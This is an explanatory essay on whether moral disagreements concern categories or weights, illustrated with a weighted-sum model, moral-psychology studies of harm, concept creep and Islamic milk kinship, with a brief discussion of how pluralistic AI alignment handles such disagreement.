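# Disagreement over the categories of harm and value, and whether AI systems can accommodate it

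## What it means to disagree over categories rather than weights

People who disagree about right and wrong often agree on what is at stake. Two brothers may both see that a nursing home would make their mother safer and lonelier, but quarrel because one of them cares more about her safety. This is a weight disagreement, in which the parties describe the case alike but give its features different importance. In other quarrels, the parties disagree about what there is to weigh. One side sees an injury where the other sees none, or both sides condemn betrayal but disagree about which acts count as betrayal. These are ontological disagreements, in which the parties use different categories or draw the same category differently.

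Disagreements over categories and disagreements over weights both end with one side saying yes and the other no, so an outsider can easily confuse them. Simple arithmetic shows that this confusion has consequences, but the word "ontological" needs explaining first because three disciplines use it differently.

### Ontology in philosophy, computing and anthropology

For philosophers, ontology is the study of what there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, a philosopher who draws up an ontology tries to name the basic things that make up reality, sort them into kinds and work out how they are related.

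Computer scientists adopted the word "ontology" in the 1980s in a more modest sense. Programs written by different people can exchange information only if their symbols have the same meanings, so somebody has to write those meanings down. Computer scientist Tom Gruber's page *Ontology (Definition)* gives the standard formula, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". This means a list of the objects and concepts that people presume to exist in some area, and the relationships among them. Different tasks need different lists. The encyclopedia's example is pharmacology. The list for a program that prevents harmful drug interactions might need few concepts from drug chemistry, while the list for a program that synthesises drugs might leave out interactions, without either list being wrong.

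The anthropologists' use is the most ambitious. *Ontological turn, the* (Heywood, 2017) describes a movement that objects to the ordinary idea of culture, on which there are many worldviews but only one world. Its proponents suggest that worlds may vary too. Suppose a woman points to a tree and tells an ethnographer that it is a spirit. If he writes that she "believes" this, he implies that she is mistaken, since to her it is a fact. The movement advises him to ask instead how his own concepts would have to change for her statement to make sense. Proponents insist that this is only a method, and that they are not claiming Cuban diviners live in a separate universe. Heywood reports that critics think the method already assumes that ideas and things may not be distinct, which is an assumption about reality.

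An ontology here is the set of categories and relations that a person, community or system uses to say what there is in a situation. This is close to Gruber's sense of the word, but it covers people as well as machines. It leaves open whether the categories are correct, and it does not imply that people with different ontologies live in different worlds. As the anthropologists point out, the person describing the disagreement has an ontology too.

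### A model with weights and features

Suppose that the badness of an option is a sum. List the features that count against an option, record how much of each it has, multiply each amount by a weight for its importance, and add up:

badness = (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

A community prefers the option with the lowest total.

Decision theorists have developed this idea more carefully. Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) derives a person's preferences from which properties of the options the person attends to and from a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of those properties. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls their theory a rebranded multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. That flexibility lets one feature change the importance of another, which a plain sum does not allow. Their *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017)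 treats moral theories in the same way, splitting each into which properties matter and how they matter. A plain sum is enough for present purposes.

Two communities can disagree about an option in three ways. They may disagree about the facts, or how much of a feature the option has. They may disagree about the weights, or how much each feature matters. Or they may disagree about the categories, which include both the features to consider and what makes an option count as having one.

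Suppose a doctor has a grave diagnosis to deliver and can tell either the patient's family or the patient first. Two features count, distress and breach of confidence, written as a pair (d, b).

Community A describes each option by how much distress it causes and whether it is a breach. Telling the family first is (1, 1), since it causes some distress and the news reaches others before the patient, which is a breach. Telling the patient first is (2, 0), since it causes more distress but is not a breach. A gives distress a weight of 1 and breach a weight of 3, so telling the family first scores 4 and telling the patient first scores 2. A's doctors choose the lower score and tell the patient first.

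Community C describes the case exactly as A does but gives breach a weight of only 0.5, so A and C disagree over weights. Telling the family now scores 1.5 against 2, and C's doctors tell them.

Community B uses the same weights as A. But in B, news of a grave diagnosis belongs to the family, so the breach is bypassing the family. B therefore describes telling the family first as (1, 0), which scores 1, and telling the patient first as (2, 1), which scores 5. So B's doctors also tell the family first.

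| Community | Weights (d, b) | Family first | Patient first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (1, 1), score 4 | (2, 0), score 2 | patient first |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 0), score 1 | (2, 1), score 5 | family first |
| C | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1), score 1.5 | (2, 0), score 2 | family first |

A disagreement of fact would be a third kind. If A's doctors came to think that patients who hear first suffer a distress of 5 instead of 2, A would score the options 4 against 5 and switch to telling the family, without changing its weights or categories. A study of patients could settle whether the doctors were right about the distress, but not whether going round the family is a breach.

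This one choice does not distinguish B from C. Dietrich and List call the general problem "the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", meaning that two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. In their extreme case, two theories agree on every verdict, but B and C would disagree in other cases.

The next case is whether to tell a patient's employer about the illness. This time all three communities describe the options alike, with telling the employer as (1, 1) and silence as (2, 0). C scores telling at 1.5 and silence at 2, so it approves of telling. B scores telling at 4 and silence at 2, so it condemns telling, as A does.

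Now take an observer who has seen only the diagnosis case and who assumes that everyone describes it as A does. B chose (1, 1) over (2, 0), on that description, so the observer concludes that B must weigh breach less than distress. The employer case has the same numbers, so the observer predicts that B will tell the employer. The prediction is wrong, and B is in fact as strict about confidences as A. Nor can the observer repair the error by adjusting the weights. B's first choice requires a weight on breach below the weight on distress, and its second requires the opposite. No pair of weights fits both. (With real people such a clash is a hint and no more, since they are sometimes inconsistent and may weigh a thing differently in different settings.)

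The same error appears in experiments. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied programs that infer people's values from their actions. In their example, Alice wants coffee and would much prefer a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked. She therefore goes to the fast-food place, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers it.

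In the simulated version, Alice became a walker in a maze. The maze's blocks had notches that could be walked through, but some walkers noticed them and others treated them as solid wall. In the hard condition, the walker reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only the walker's values assigned a high probability to the walker preferring the other goal. A program that inferred both the walker's values and how the walker represented the maze identified the preference correctly. The judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's.

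The parallel is limited because the maze has a true map and Alice's version of it is incomplete, so her case is partly one of ignorance. Nobody has an equivalent standard for confidences that would show B's description to be wrong. In both cases, though, the observer mistakes a difference in description for a difference in what people care about.

### How categories can differ

Sometimes one side lacks a category. Rane and colleagues mention a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what one is, and who seems to a naive onlooker to want to be hit. A deeper example comes from Marilyn Strathern's work among the Hageners of Papua New Guinea. According to Heywood's summary, they have no conception of nature as raw matter for people to cultivate, or of culture as what people make of it. An accusation of spoiling nature, in that sense, would not correspond to anything in their categories.

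Sometimes both sides have the category and give it a different extension, meaning the set of cases to which it applies. A and B both condemn breaches of confidence and disagree over which act is one. Dietrich and List are careful to separate a property's label from the set of things it picks out. In their example two labels happen to pick out one set: in a given election, the candidates over 50 may be the very candidates with 25 years of political experience. A and B are in the reverse position, with one label and two sets. (Whether that makes their quarrel merely verbal is a separate question.)

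Sometimes both sides have the same categories but relate them differently. Heywood retells an anecdote from Claude Lévi-Strauss about the sixteenth century. While the Spanish were debating whether Amerindians had souls, the people of the Antilles were drowning captured Spanish soldiers to find out whether they were ghosts or had bodies like the islanders' own. Both wanted to know whether the strangers were human, but the Spanish took the body for granted and doubted the soul, while the islanders did the reverse.

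These differences are linked in practice. B draws the boundary of "breach" where it does because it relates the patient to the family in a way that makes the patient's news the family's news. Someone who looked only at the boundary would see that A and B differ but not why.

### Is a missing category only a feature with weight zero?

An economist might object that the distinction between categories and weights is only a matter of notation, because a community that lacks a category behaves like one that gives it no weight. On this view, if we listed every feature that anyone cares about and let each community give any of them a weight of zero, every disagreement over categories would become a disagreement over weights.

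Some disagreements over categories can be fully described as differences in weight. Dietrich and List discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. If the partner cooperates, a player who defects gets 3 and the partner gets 0, while a player who cooperates gets 2 and so does the partner. A selfish player compares 3 with 2 and defects. A player who adds up both people's earnings compares 3 with 4 and cooperates. The selfish player knows what the partner would earn but gives it zero weight, and that fully describes the difference between the two players.

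The translation works even for the diagnosis if we split the breach into two columns, one for bypassing the patient and one for bypassing the family. With distress as the first column, telling the family first becomes (1, 1, 0), telling the patient first (2, 0, 1), telling the employer (1, 1, 1) and silence (2, 0, 0). If A's weights are (1, 3, 0), B's are (1, 0, 3) and C's are (1, 0.5, 0), every score is the same as before. So the economist can make the translation, provided that somebody has recorded the extra feature and that everyone accepts that it exists and agrees which cases have it.

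It fails without the record, because a table with columns only for distress and for A's kind of breach has no column for bypassed families to which a weight could apply. Economists who study unawareness meet the same difficulty. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who has never conceived of certain kinds of supplier. She writes her contracts without them in mind, rather than judging them unlikely, and some suppliers may find no contract they can accept. If she is unaware of high-cost kinds, those suppliers have a reason to tell her they exist. But if she is unaware only of low-cost kinds, no supplier tells her, because the news would make the others look worse and the low-cost ones already benefit from her ignorance. Applying this to morals is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a missing category will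 come to light by itself.

The translation also fails when communities dispute a category's boundary. Even if the table has a column for bypassing the family, they may disagree about whether a cousin counts as family, or whether the doctor has bypassed a brother who heard the news an hour late. If they fill in the column differently as a result, no choice of weights will remove their disagreement over the entries, though one can always split the column again.

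Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show what happens when the list of features is refined too far. A polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest, so taking the medium slice is fine when there is a bigger one and rude when there is not. No single ranking of the slices produces both verdicts. Describing each slice together with the whole occasion on which it was offered would make a ranking possible, but no option would ever occur twice, so a ranking could be found to fit any set of verdicts. Features refined that far can't be used to predict the verdict in the next case, which is what the weights were for.

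In the last kind of failure, one side may fully understand a category but deny that it refers to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can define a unicorn as a thing with a horn without supposing that there are any. In the earlier example of the tree that is a spirit, a logger might think that killing a spirit would be terrible, but fell the tree because he believes there are no spirits. He gives harm to spirits a high weight but counts the amount of harm as zero. Another logger might accept that the spirit is there and not care, which makes the weight zero. Weight times amount is zero in both cases, so the two loggers are identical in the sum. In an argument, though, the first would need convincing about the tree and the second about what spirits are owed.

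If the first logger and the villagers accepted the same test for spirits, they would be disagreeing about a fact. Often there is no such test, and recording the logger's view as a weight of zero then wrongly describes the logger as indifferent.

### How the question reached AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Alignment researchers who took up pluralism mostly meant a plurality of values or preferences. They cite Isaiah Berlin as their philosophical ancestor. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) summarizes his view, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure that would let anyone rank them on a single scale, and better information would not supply one. Taken strictly, this view counts against using a weighted sum at all, because a weighted sum needs a common unit. But it still concerns a conflict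 between goods that all the parties can name.

The alignment literature has largely kept to that picture. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents the task as navigating different people's partly overlapping and sometimes conflicting sets of values. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, reviewed projects of this sort and found that many had no underlying theory of value pluralism. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. A recorded preference is limited evidence of what someone values, because it includes B's choice to tell the family first but leaves out B's description of the case.

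Categories entered the discussion from cognitive science and design. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before their values can be aligned. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, argue that critics of AI systems have paid close attention to values and bias but much less to what the systems treat as existing. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then told it that the request came from Iran. The new picture had a supposedly Iranian style, but the tree was still an isolated trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Someone analyzing values would ask whether the picture represents Iran fairly. Haghighi and colleagues also ask whether a tree stops at the ground or includes its roots and the fungi with which it exchanges nutrients. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and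 the Worlds It Misses*, extends this criticism to pluralistic alignment, arguing that it can collect any number of opinions about a fixed set of categories without ever opening the categories to dispute.

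## What counts as harm: the evidence from moral psychology

Harm is a useful category for distinguishing disagreements about categories from disagreements about weights, because almost everyone is against it. If two communities both condemn harm but disagree about whether an act is wrong, there are at least three possible reasons. They may have different concepts of harm, and so disagree about whether anyone was harmed even when they agree on everything that happened. They may share the concept but hold different beliefs about causes, as when only one of them thinks a certain mushroom is poisonous. Or they may hold different beliefs about who can be harmed, such as whether the dead can be.

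Disagreements about the concept of harm are ontological, those about its causes are factual, and those about its victims can be either, depending on whether the two sides accept a common test. Psychologists and anthropologists have used all three kinds of disagreement to explain the same interviews. Some of the best-known results don't fit any of these explanations well. They suggest that communities can agree about which acts are harmful but disagree about whether an act has to be harmful to be wrong.

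### The widow's fish and the father's soul

The dispute grew out of a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel used in the 1970s to show that even young children distinguish morality from convention. Stich (2024) describes the procedure in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*. An interviewer tells a child a short story about someone who breaks a rule, then asks whether that was OK, whether it would be OK in another place or at another time, and whether it would be OK if a teacher or a priest said there was no rule against it. By the age of four, children typically answered that pushing another child off a swing would be wrong anywhere and whatever the teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel came to define morality as a matter of justice, rights and welfare, and by welfare he largely meant the avoidance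 of harm.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that this definition held outside the West. In 1987 he, Mahapatra and Miller published a comparison of Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, with Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. According to Shweder's *Culture and moral development* (2012), the informants were adults and children aged five to thirteen. They came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar and from Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park.

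The interviewers used 39 stories. In one, the eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The interviewers asked eight questions about each story, including how serious the violation was, whether it was a sin, whether it would be wrong if nobody knew, whether the rule could change if most people wanted it to, and whether the offender should be stopped or punished. The Indians thought eating the chicken and eating the fish were serious wrongs, while the Americans saw nothing morally wrong with either. Every Indian group treated the practices in the stories as universal obligations. Shweder and his co-authors concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a mere convention.

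Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two populations had not been judging the same acts. Haidt (1992) sets out their argument in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will therefore act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. They also believe that the son's chicken dinner will keep his father's soul from salvation. Americans, too, think it is wrong to insult a spouse or ruin a father. On this account, the Indians and the Americans have the same concept of harm and consider it equally important, but only the Indians think these acts cause harm.

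The case of the widow involves a belief about causes, that fish arouses desire, and a belief about victims, that a dead husband can suffer. An American who came to believe that fish arouses desire would still not think the husband was harmed, because he believes the husband no longer exists. He would be like the logger who fells the tree because he believes there are no spirits.

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, accept that one could read the rule about chicken as protecting the father, but they point out that the Brahmans justified it in terms of polluting the soul and defiling the body. This gives Shweder's side some evidence that the rule was about more than harm to the father, though not strong evidence, since people are often poor at explaining why they condemn things.

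Two further questions would help. Researchers could ask people in Bhubaneswar whether it would still be wrong for a widow to eat fish if fish had no effect on her desires and her husband's spirit was at peace whatever she ate. If they said no, then the wrong lay in the harm, and Turiel and his colleagues were right about this case. If they said yes, something besides that harm makes it wrong. Researchers could also ask Chicagoans whether the son has harmed his father if his dinner really does shut his father out of salvation. If they said yes, they would share the Indians' concept of harm and lack only their beliefs. If they accepted the premise but still said no, perhaps because they think that only living bodies and minds can be harmed, then the concepts would differ.

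Both questions are hard to ask, partly because people cannot always suppose what an experimenter asks them to suppose. Paul Rozin and his colleagues told people that the cockroach in their glass of juice had been fully sterilised, but they still refused to take a sip. The supposition itself can also be a problem. For an orthodox Brahman, being polluted may simply be what it is for a soul to be in a bad state, rather than something that damages the soul as poison damages the liver. Asking him to imagine the pollution without the damage would then be like asking a doctor to imagine a broken leg in perfect condition, and it would be hard to separate the Brahman's beliefs about causes from his concept of harm.

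### Asking whether anyone was hurt

Another approach is to look for acts in which people see no harm. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in its poorer northeast. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same number of each of low status. The high-status adults were all university students.

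The stories were about private acts that the researchers expected to offend people without hurting anyone. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks the promise he made to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. The researchers used this last story only with adults.

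To meet Turiel's objection, the interviewers asked after each story whether anyone was hurt, who, and how. They also asked whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether the actor should be stopped or punished. Finally, they described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Anyone who said one country's custom was bad was treating the act as universally wrong.

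These are the adults' answers as average percentages across the five stories. The last column leaves out every case in which the respondent saw some harm or was not bothered.

| Adults | Said someone was or might be harmed | Said it was universally wrong | Universally wrong, harmless and offensive cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, high status | 41 | 26 | 33 |
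| Porto Alegre, low status | 51 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 28 | 14 | 10 |

In Recife, the students and their poorer neighbours were about as likely to see harm, but the poorer group was far more likely to call the acts universally wrong. Class made a bigger difference than country, and students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with poorer people in their own city. The differences in the harm column were not statistically significant, though with 30 people per group, the study could have missed real ones. The last column largely addresses this concern, because the gap between the classes remains among people who had said outright that nobody was hurt.

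The children's answers support the same conclusion. Children were no more likely than adults to find a victim, but on the four stories that both heard (one group heard a substitute for the kissing story), they called the acts universally wrong 69 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for adults. They did so even though the interviewers had taught them in a warm-up exercise that some foreign customs are fine.

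Haidt and colleagues also checked how well people's answers about harm matched their verdicts. An answer matched if the person said someone was hurt and called the act universally wrong, or said nobody was hurt and did not call it universally wrong. In the four most permissive groups, answers about harm matched the verdict in 66 per cent of cases, and answers about being bothered matched it in 55 per cent. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, answers about being bothered matched more often, in 70 per cent of cases compared with 56 per cent for harm.

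Rich and poor participants, and Americans and Brazilians, roughly agreed about how often somebody was hurt in the five acts, which suggests that they have similar concepts of harm. They differed over whether a harmless act can be wrong, and so in how they connect harm to wrongness. This is an ontological disagreement about the category of moral wrong. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) argue more broadly, in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, that theories of moral reasoning leave too little room for people to conceive of morality itself differently. They mention a study in which Buddhist monks from Ladakh scored lower than laypeople on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which had no good way to account for the monks' principles of cooperation and nonviolence.

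Stich doubts that the Brazilian study answers Turiel, because it did not use Turiel's test. The researchers never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable, and they did ask about punishment, which Turiel's school considers irrelevant to whether a judgment is moral. The study's own figures support the point about punishment. Of the Philadelphia students, 62 per cent wanted the boy who came to school without his uniform to be stopped or punished, but only 7 per cent thought that going without one was universally wrong. Stich's objection is now much weaker, though, because later studies did use Turiel's test. He reports that Berniūnas and colleagues put similar stories to people in non-Western societies, in studies from 2016 and 2020, and participants still judged a number of the harmless acts to be morally wrong.

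### Whether the harmless acts were harmless

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein give a more damaging reply, which is that people did see victims in these stories, whatever they told the interviewer. Their theory of dyadic morality holds that every moral judgment involves perceiving an agent who causes damage and a vulnerable party who suffers it. If they are right, the term "harmless wrong" describes the researcher's view of the act, not the participant's.

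In a series of interviews, Haidt asked people why it was wrong for a brother and sister to have loving, safe and consensual sex. When someone mentioned the risk of birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used contraception, and continued to rebut each reason until the person had none left. Haidt took this as a sign that their judgment had never come from reasons. Gray and colleagues question whether people ever accepted that the act was harmless. Someone who has lost the argument about contraception may still think that the siblings will be hurt. In the Brazilian study, where nobody challenged people's answers in this way, 59 per cent of adults thought that a brother and sister kissing might harm somebody.

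Haidt and his co-authors suspected that answers like these often come from people who condemn first and look for a victim afterwards. For example, one child who disapproved of the woman with the flag explained, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tried to test this account in 2014 by hurrying people. If people look for victims only after condemning, those with less time should find fewer, but under time pressure people saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. This counts against the idea that people search slowly for excuses. It doesn't show that they perceived harm before they disapproved, since disapproval can also be quick and may immediately lead people to see a victim.

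Later experiments give some support to each side. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, asked 526 Americans to imagine two buckets, one of water hot enough to be very painful but not to burn, and one of a stranger's urine, described as completely sterile. Each participant judged a single act, in which either they or a friend put a hand into one of the buckets for three seconds. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who rated harmfulness gave the water 4.41 and the urine 3.66. People told that the urine was sterile still rated three seconds in it as moderately harmful, which is what Gray and Schein would expect.

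In a second experiment, 128 people rated twenty acts, including breaking a leg and eating one's pet dog, for harmfulness, grossness and wrongness on 100-point scales. Some imagined the acts happening to themselves and others imagined them happening to a friend. When the friend was the victim, each extra point of harmfulness went with about 0.6 of a point of wrongness, and each extra point of grossness with 0.3. When people imagined doing the acts to themselves, the two figures were roughly reversed. Grossness predicted condemnation even after Dungan and colleagues controlled for harmfulness. These results are harder to reconcile with a harm-only theory, because people were responding to more than harm as they rated it.

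Judgments of harm also depend on who suffers the act. Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013), in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, gave 331 Americans stories about harmful and impure acts that a character did either to himself or to someone else. On average, the impure acts scored 4.3 out of 7 for harmfulness and the harmful ones 4.4, which is no real difference. But the harmfulness score averaged how damaging the act seemed and how angry it made people, so it did not measure harm alone. Acts against oneself scored higher for impurity than for harmfulness. Once the researchers removed the overlap between the two scores, this was true even of acts they designed as physical injuries. To these Americans, an act seemed more like harm when someone else suffered it.

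That may help explain why the Brazilian interviews and the American ratings look so different. Asking people who was hurt, and how, prompts them to name a second person and an injury, and adults in the Brazilian study named a victim other than the actor in only 13 per cent of cases. People using a sliding scale for "harmful" don't have to name either. They can use it to register danger, degradation or plain disapproval, and the rating doesn't show which.

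Gray and colleagues also object to the idea that wrongs of purity are separate from wrongs of harm. Psychologists published 215 articles with "purity" in the title or abstract between 2005 and 2019, up from 3 in the previous fifteen years, and these articles used the word in about nine different ways, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. Gray and colleagues argue that the nine shared the absence of any obvious case of one person harming another. If so, a finding that a community "moralises purity" may mainly show that the psychologists had a narrow concept of harm and needed a name for the wrongs it left out.

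Their alternative, though, explains purity by what they call a broad, pluralistic harm, which depends on a culture's own understanding of what is harmful. The broader that notion becomes, the easier it is to find harm in everything people condemn, and the less informative it is to say that all morality is about harm. The notion also leaves room for the difference that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Two cultures may both look for an agent who damages a victim and still disagree about whether a stained soul is damaged, in which case they share a template for moral judgment but apply "harm" to different things.

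### Who is vulnerable

Turiel had said that cultures differ in their assumptions about what is harmful and who can be harmed. Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues have developed the second idea into a measure of what they call assumptions of vulnerability. They ask Americans how vulnerable to harm various targets are, grouping the targets into the environment, people whom society treats as outsiders, the powerful and the divine. Liberals tend to see the environment and outsiders as more vulnerable than conservatives do, while conservatives give higher ratings than liberals to the powerful and the divine. Liberals also see larger differences in vulnerability between groups of people. The researchers argue that these assumptions help explain disputes over issues such as abortion, immigration and policing, without any need to suppose that the two sides have different kinds of morality.

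This is a persuasive account of how people who share a concept of harm can reach opposite verdicts. A conservative and a liberal who disagree about how much danger police officers face can agree completely about what would count as harm to an officer. Much of their disagreement is factual, and injury statistics could settle some of it.

The ratings are harder to interpret when people disagree about whether a target can be harmed. An atheist will presumably rate God as not vulnerable because he thinks there is no God. A devout believer might give the same rating because she thinks God is beyond injury. The atheist is denying that the victim exists, while the believer is making a claim about what harm is and what sort of being can undergo it. A low rating for a rich executive could likewise mean that he seldom gets hurt or that he can afford to recover. It could also mean that the respondent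 doesn't much mind if he gets hurt, in which case it would reflect how much weight the respondent gives to the harm.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that concepts of harm also change over time within a single society, and named the process "concept creep". He traced six concepts through the psychological literature: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each had spread outward to new kinds of case and downward to milder ones.

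When Dan Olweus began studying bullying in the 1970s, the term meant intentional, repeated aggression among schoolchildren by someone stronger against someone weaker. Researchers later applied it to adults in workplaces and to conduct online, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition, intention or unequal power. The concept of abuse expanded in a similar way, from physical and sexual acts to emotional mistreatment and then to neglect, which may consist of failing to act.

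Some concept creep could have the same explanation that Turiel gave for the widow's fish. If psychologists began to call neglect a form of abuse because they found that neglected children suffer as badly as beaten ones, they learned something about causes, and their concept of harm need not have changed. That explanation is much less plausible for bullying at work. People in 1975 already knew that some managers humiliated their staff and made them miserable, but they did not yet count this as bullying.

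Even then, bullying is only one kind of harm. Someone in 1975 could have agreed that the manager was harming his staff but found "bullying" an odd word for it. The spread to milder cases is better evidence about harm itself. If people come to count as an injury something they used to know about and dismiss as an unpleasant part of life, the boundary of harm has moved without any change in what they believe happened. However, Haslam's history mostly covers what psychologists wrote, so it does not show that everyone else's views changed too.

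The strongest evidence that the concept of harm itself can vary comes from within Western societies, not from the well-known comparisons between cultures. The answers from Bhubaneswar are consistent with a shared concept of harm and different beliefs about fish and the dead, but they do not prove that the concept is shared. The Brazilian and American answers show a real difference in categories, but the difference is in how harm relates to wrongness. Differences in assumptions about who is vulnerable are mostly disagreements about the facts and who the victims are. To show that two cultures have different concepts of harm, an interviewer would have to find people from each who agree about what happened and to whom, but disagree about whether it was harm. The question for Chicago about the father's soul was meant to test this, but none of these studies included it.

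## Kinship, personhood, consent and offence: four cases

Unlike the characters in a psychologist's story, the people in the following four disputes had something at stake. In each, one side complained of a wrong that depended on a particular category, and a hospital, parliament, university or court that lacked the category, or drew it differently, had to deal with the complaint. A dispute was partly ontological if the two sides would still have disagreed after agreeing on everything that happened and giving the same importance to everything they both recognised.

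### Kinship: milk siblings and milk banks

Very small and premature babies are prone to necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, and human milk helps protect them. When a mother can't supply enough, some hospitals turn to a milk bank, which collects milk from screened donors and usually pasteurises it. Gribble, Zambrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Human milk bank services and Islamic milk kinship* that the disease is 46 per cent less common among such babies fed donor milk than among those fed formula. A bank has no medical reason to tell two families that their babies drank milk from the same woman, and it may not know if it pools milk from several donors.

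In Islamic law, a woman who nurses another woman's child can become the child's milk mother. Her own children, and any others she has nursed, become the child's milk siblings, and milk siblings may not marry. Suppose a hospital's milk bank gives one donor's milk to a boy and a girl from unrelated families, who meet 25 years later and marry. By the hospital's standards nothing has gone wrong, since both babies survived and the couple are not genetic relatives. But on a strict reading of the law, the hospital has led a brother and sister to marry. The hospital also recognizes siblings, but only those related by birth or adoption.

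The American anthropologist David Schneider would have warned against assuming that the hospital's version is the real one and the jurists' version an extension of it. In *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), he argued that anthropologists had read into other societies a belief from their own, that reproduction creates the strongest ties. He had once described a relation on the Pacific island of Yap as that of father and child. When he looked again, he found that it depended on land and on the work the younger person did for the older. He came to doubt that "kinship" names anything all societies have.

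In *What Kinship Is—And Is Not* (2013), Marshall Sahlins kept the category of kinship but broadened it, defining it as a "mutuality of being" in which people are part of one another's existence. Birth can create kinship, but so can sharing food or land, and on this account nursing can make people kin as fully as birth does. Islamic law fits this account only in part, because it treats milk siblings as kin for marriage, which it forbids between them, but not for inheritance.

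Muslim scholars disagree about whether milk banks are permissible. According to *Breast Milk Donation After Perinatal Loss*, Shaykh Ibn Saalih al-'Uthaymeen prohibited them because pooling hides the donor's identity and makes kinship hard to trace, while Yusuf al-Qaradawi saw no religious objection. In 2023 the Minnesota Islamic Council endorsed pasteurised donor milk, judging the risk of creating kinship to be minimal.

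Scholars also disagree about what creates milk kinship. Gribble and colleagues list some opinions that any number of feeds is enough and others that require at least five or at least fifteen. Some scholars count milk from a bottle or tube, while others count only suckling at the breast, because they believe that is how the bond forms. Some hold that no kinship arises if the donor is unknown. A baby might, for example, receive three full feeds from one anonymous donor through a tube. The donor is then the baby's milk mother if any number of feeds by any route is enough, but not if the law requires five feeds, suckling or a known donor.

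The condition that the donor be known matters most for an anonymous milk bank. Some jurists hold that drinking the milk is enough to create kinship, and they worry that pooling creates siblings whom nobody can identify. Others rely on the same scripture but define milk siblings more narrowly, requiring a known donor, so the anonymity of pooled milk reassures them that no kinship is created.

Milk banks have adopted two main solutions. The first is to avoid creating kinship. Before KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore opened its bank in 2017, its doctors approached the country's Islamic Religious Council, which formed a committee to prepare a fatwa, a formal opinion on Islamic law. The bank keeps donors anonymous and feeds babies through a tube into the stomach. It doesn't pool milk, but it divides each woman's milk among several babies, so each baby is likely to get only two or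 three full feeds from any one donor. This design avoids kinship under several of the rival views, though not under the view that any number of feeds by any route creates it.

The second solution is to let kinship arise and keep track of it. The bank uses one or a few known donors for each baby, records who received whose milk, and sometimes introduces the families. In Britain, the national milk-banking association and the Muslim Council of Britain supported donor milk but recommended systems for tracing it.

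Avoiding kinship also loses something, because the relation always involved more than a rule about marriage. *Milk kinship hypothesis in light of epigenetic knowledge* notes that nursing ties historically supported complex social and political networks in the Middle East. A family in Singapore receives the milk but does not form these ties. A register preserves the tie, but unless the families meet, it serves mainly as a warning about marriage.

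The same paper offers a biological explanation for milk kinship, proposing that milk from the same woman might make two children genetically similar enough to endanger their offspring. Some religious leaders may find pasteurisation reassuring because it disrupts the human cells in the milk and prevents any transfer of genetic information. If inherited disease were the reason for the rule, laboratory tests could settle the matter. But the paper acknowledges that the Qur'an gives no reason for the prohibition, and it is hard to explain genetically why the baby would have to bond with the woman at her breast.

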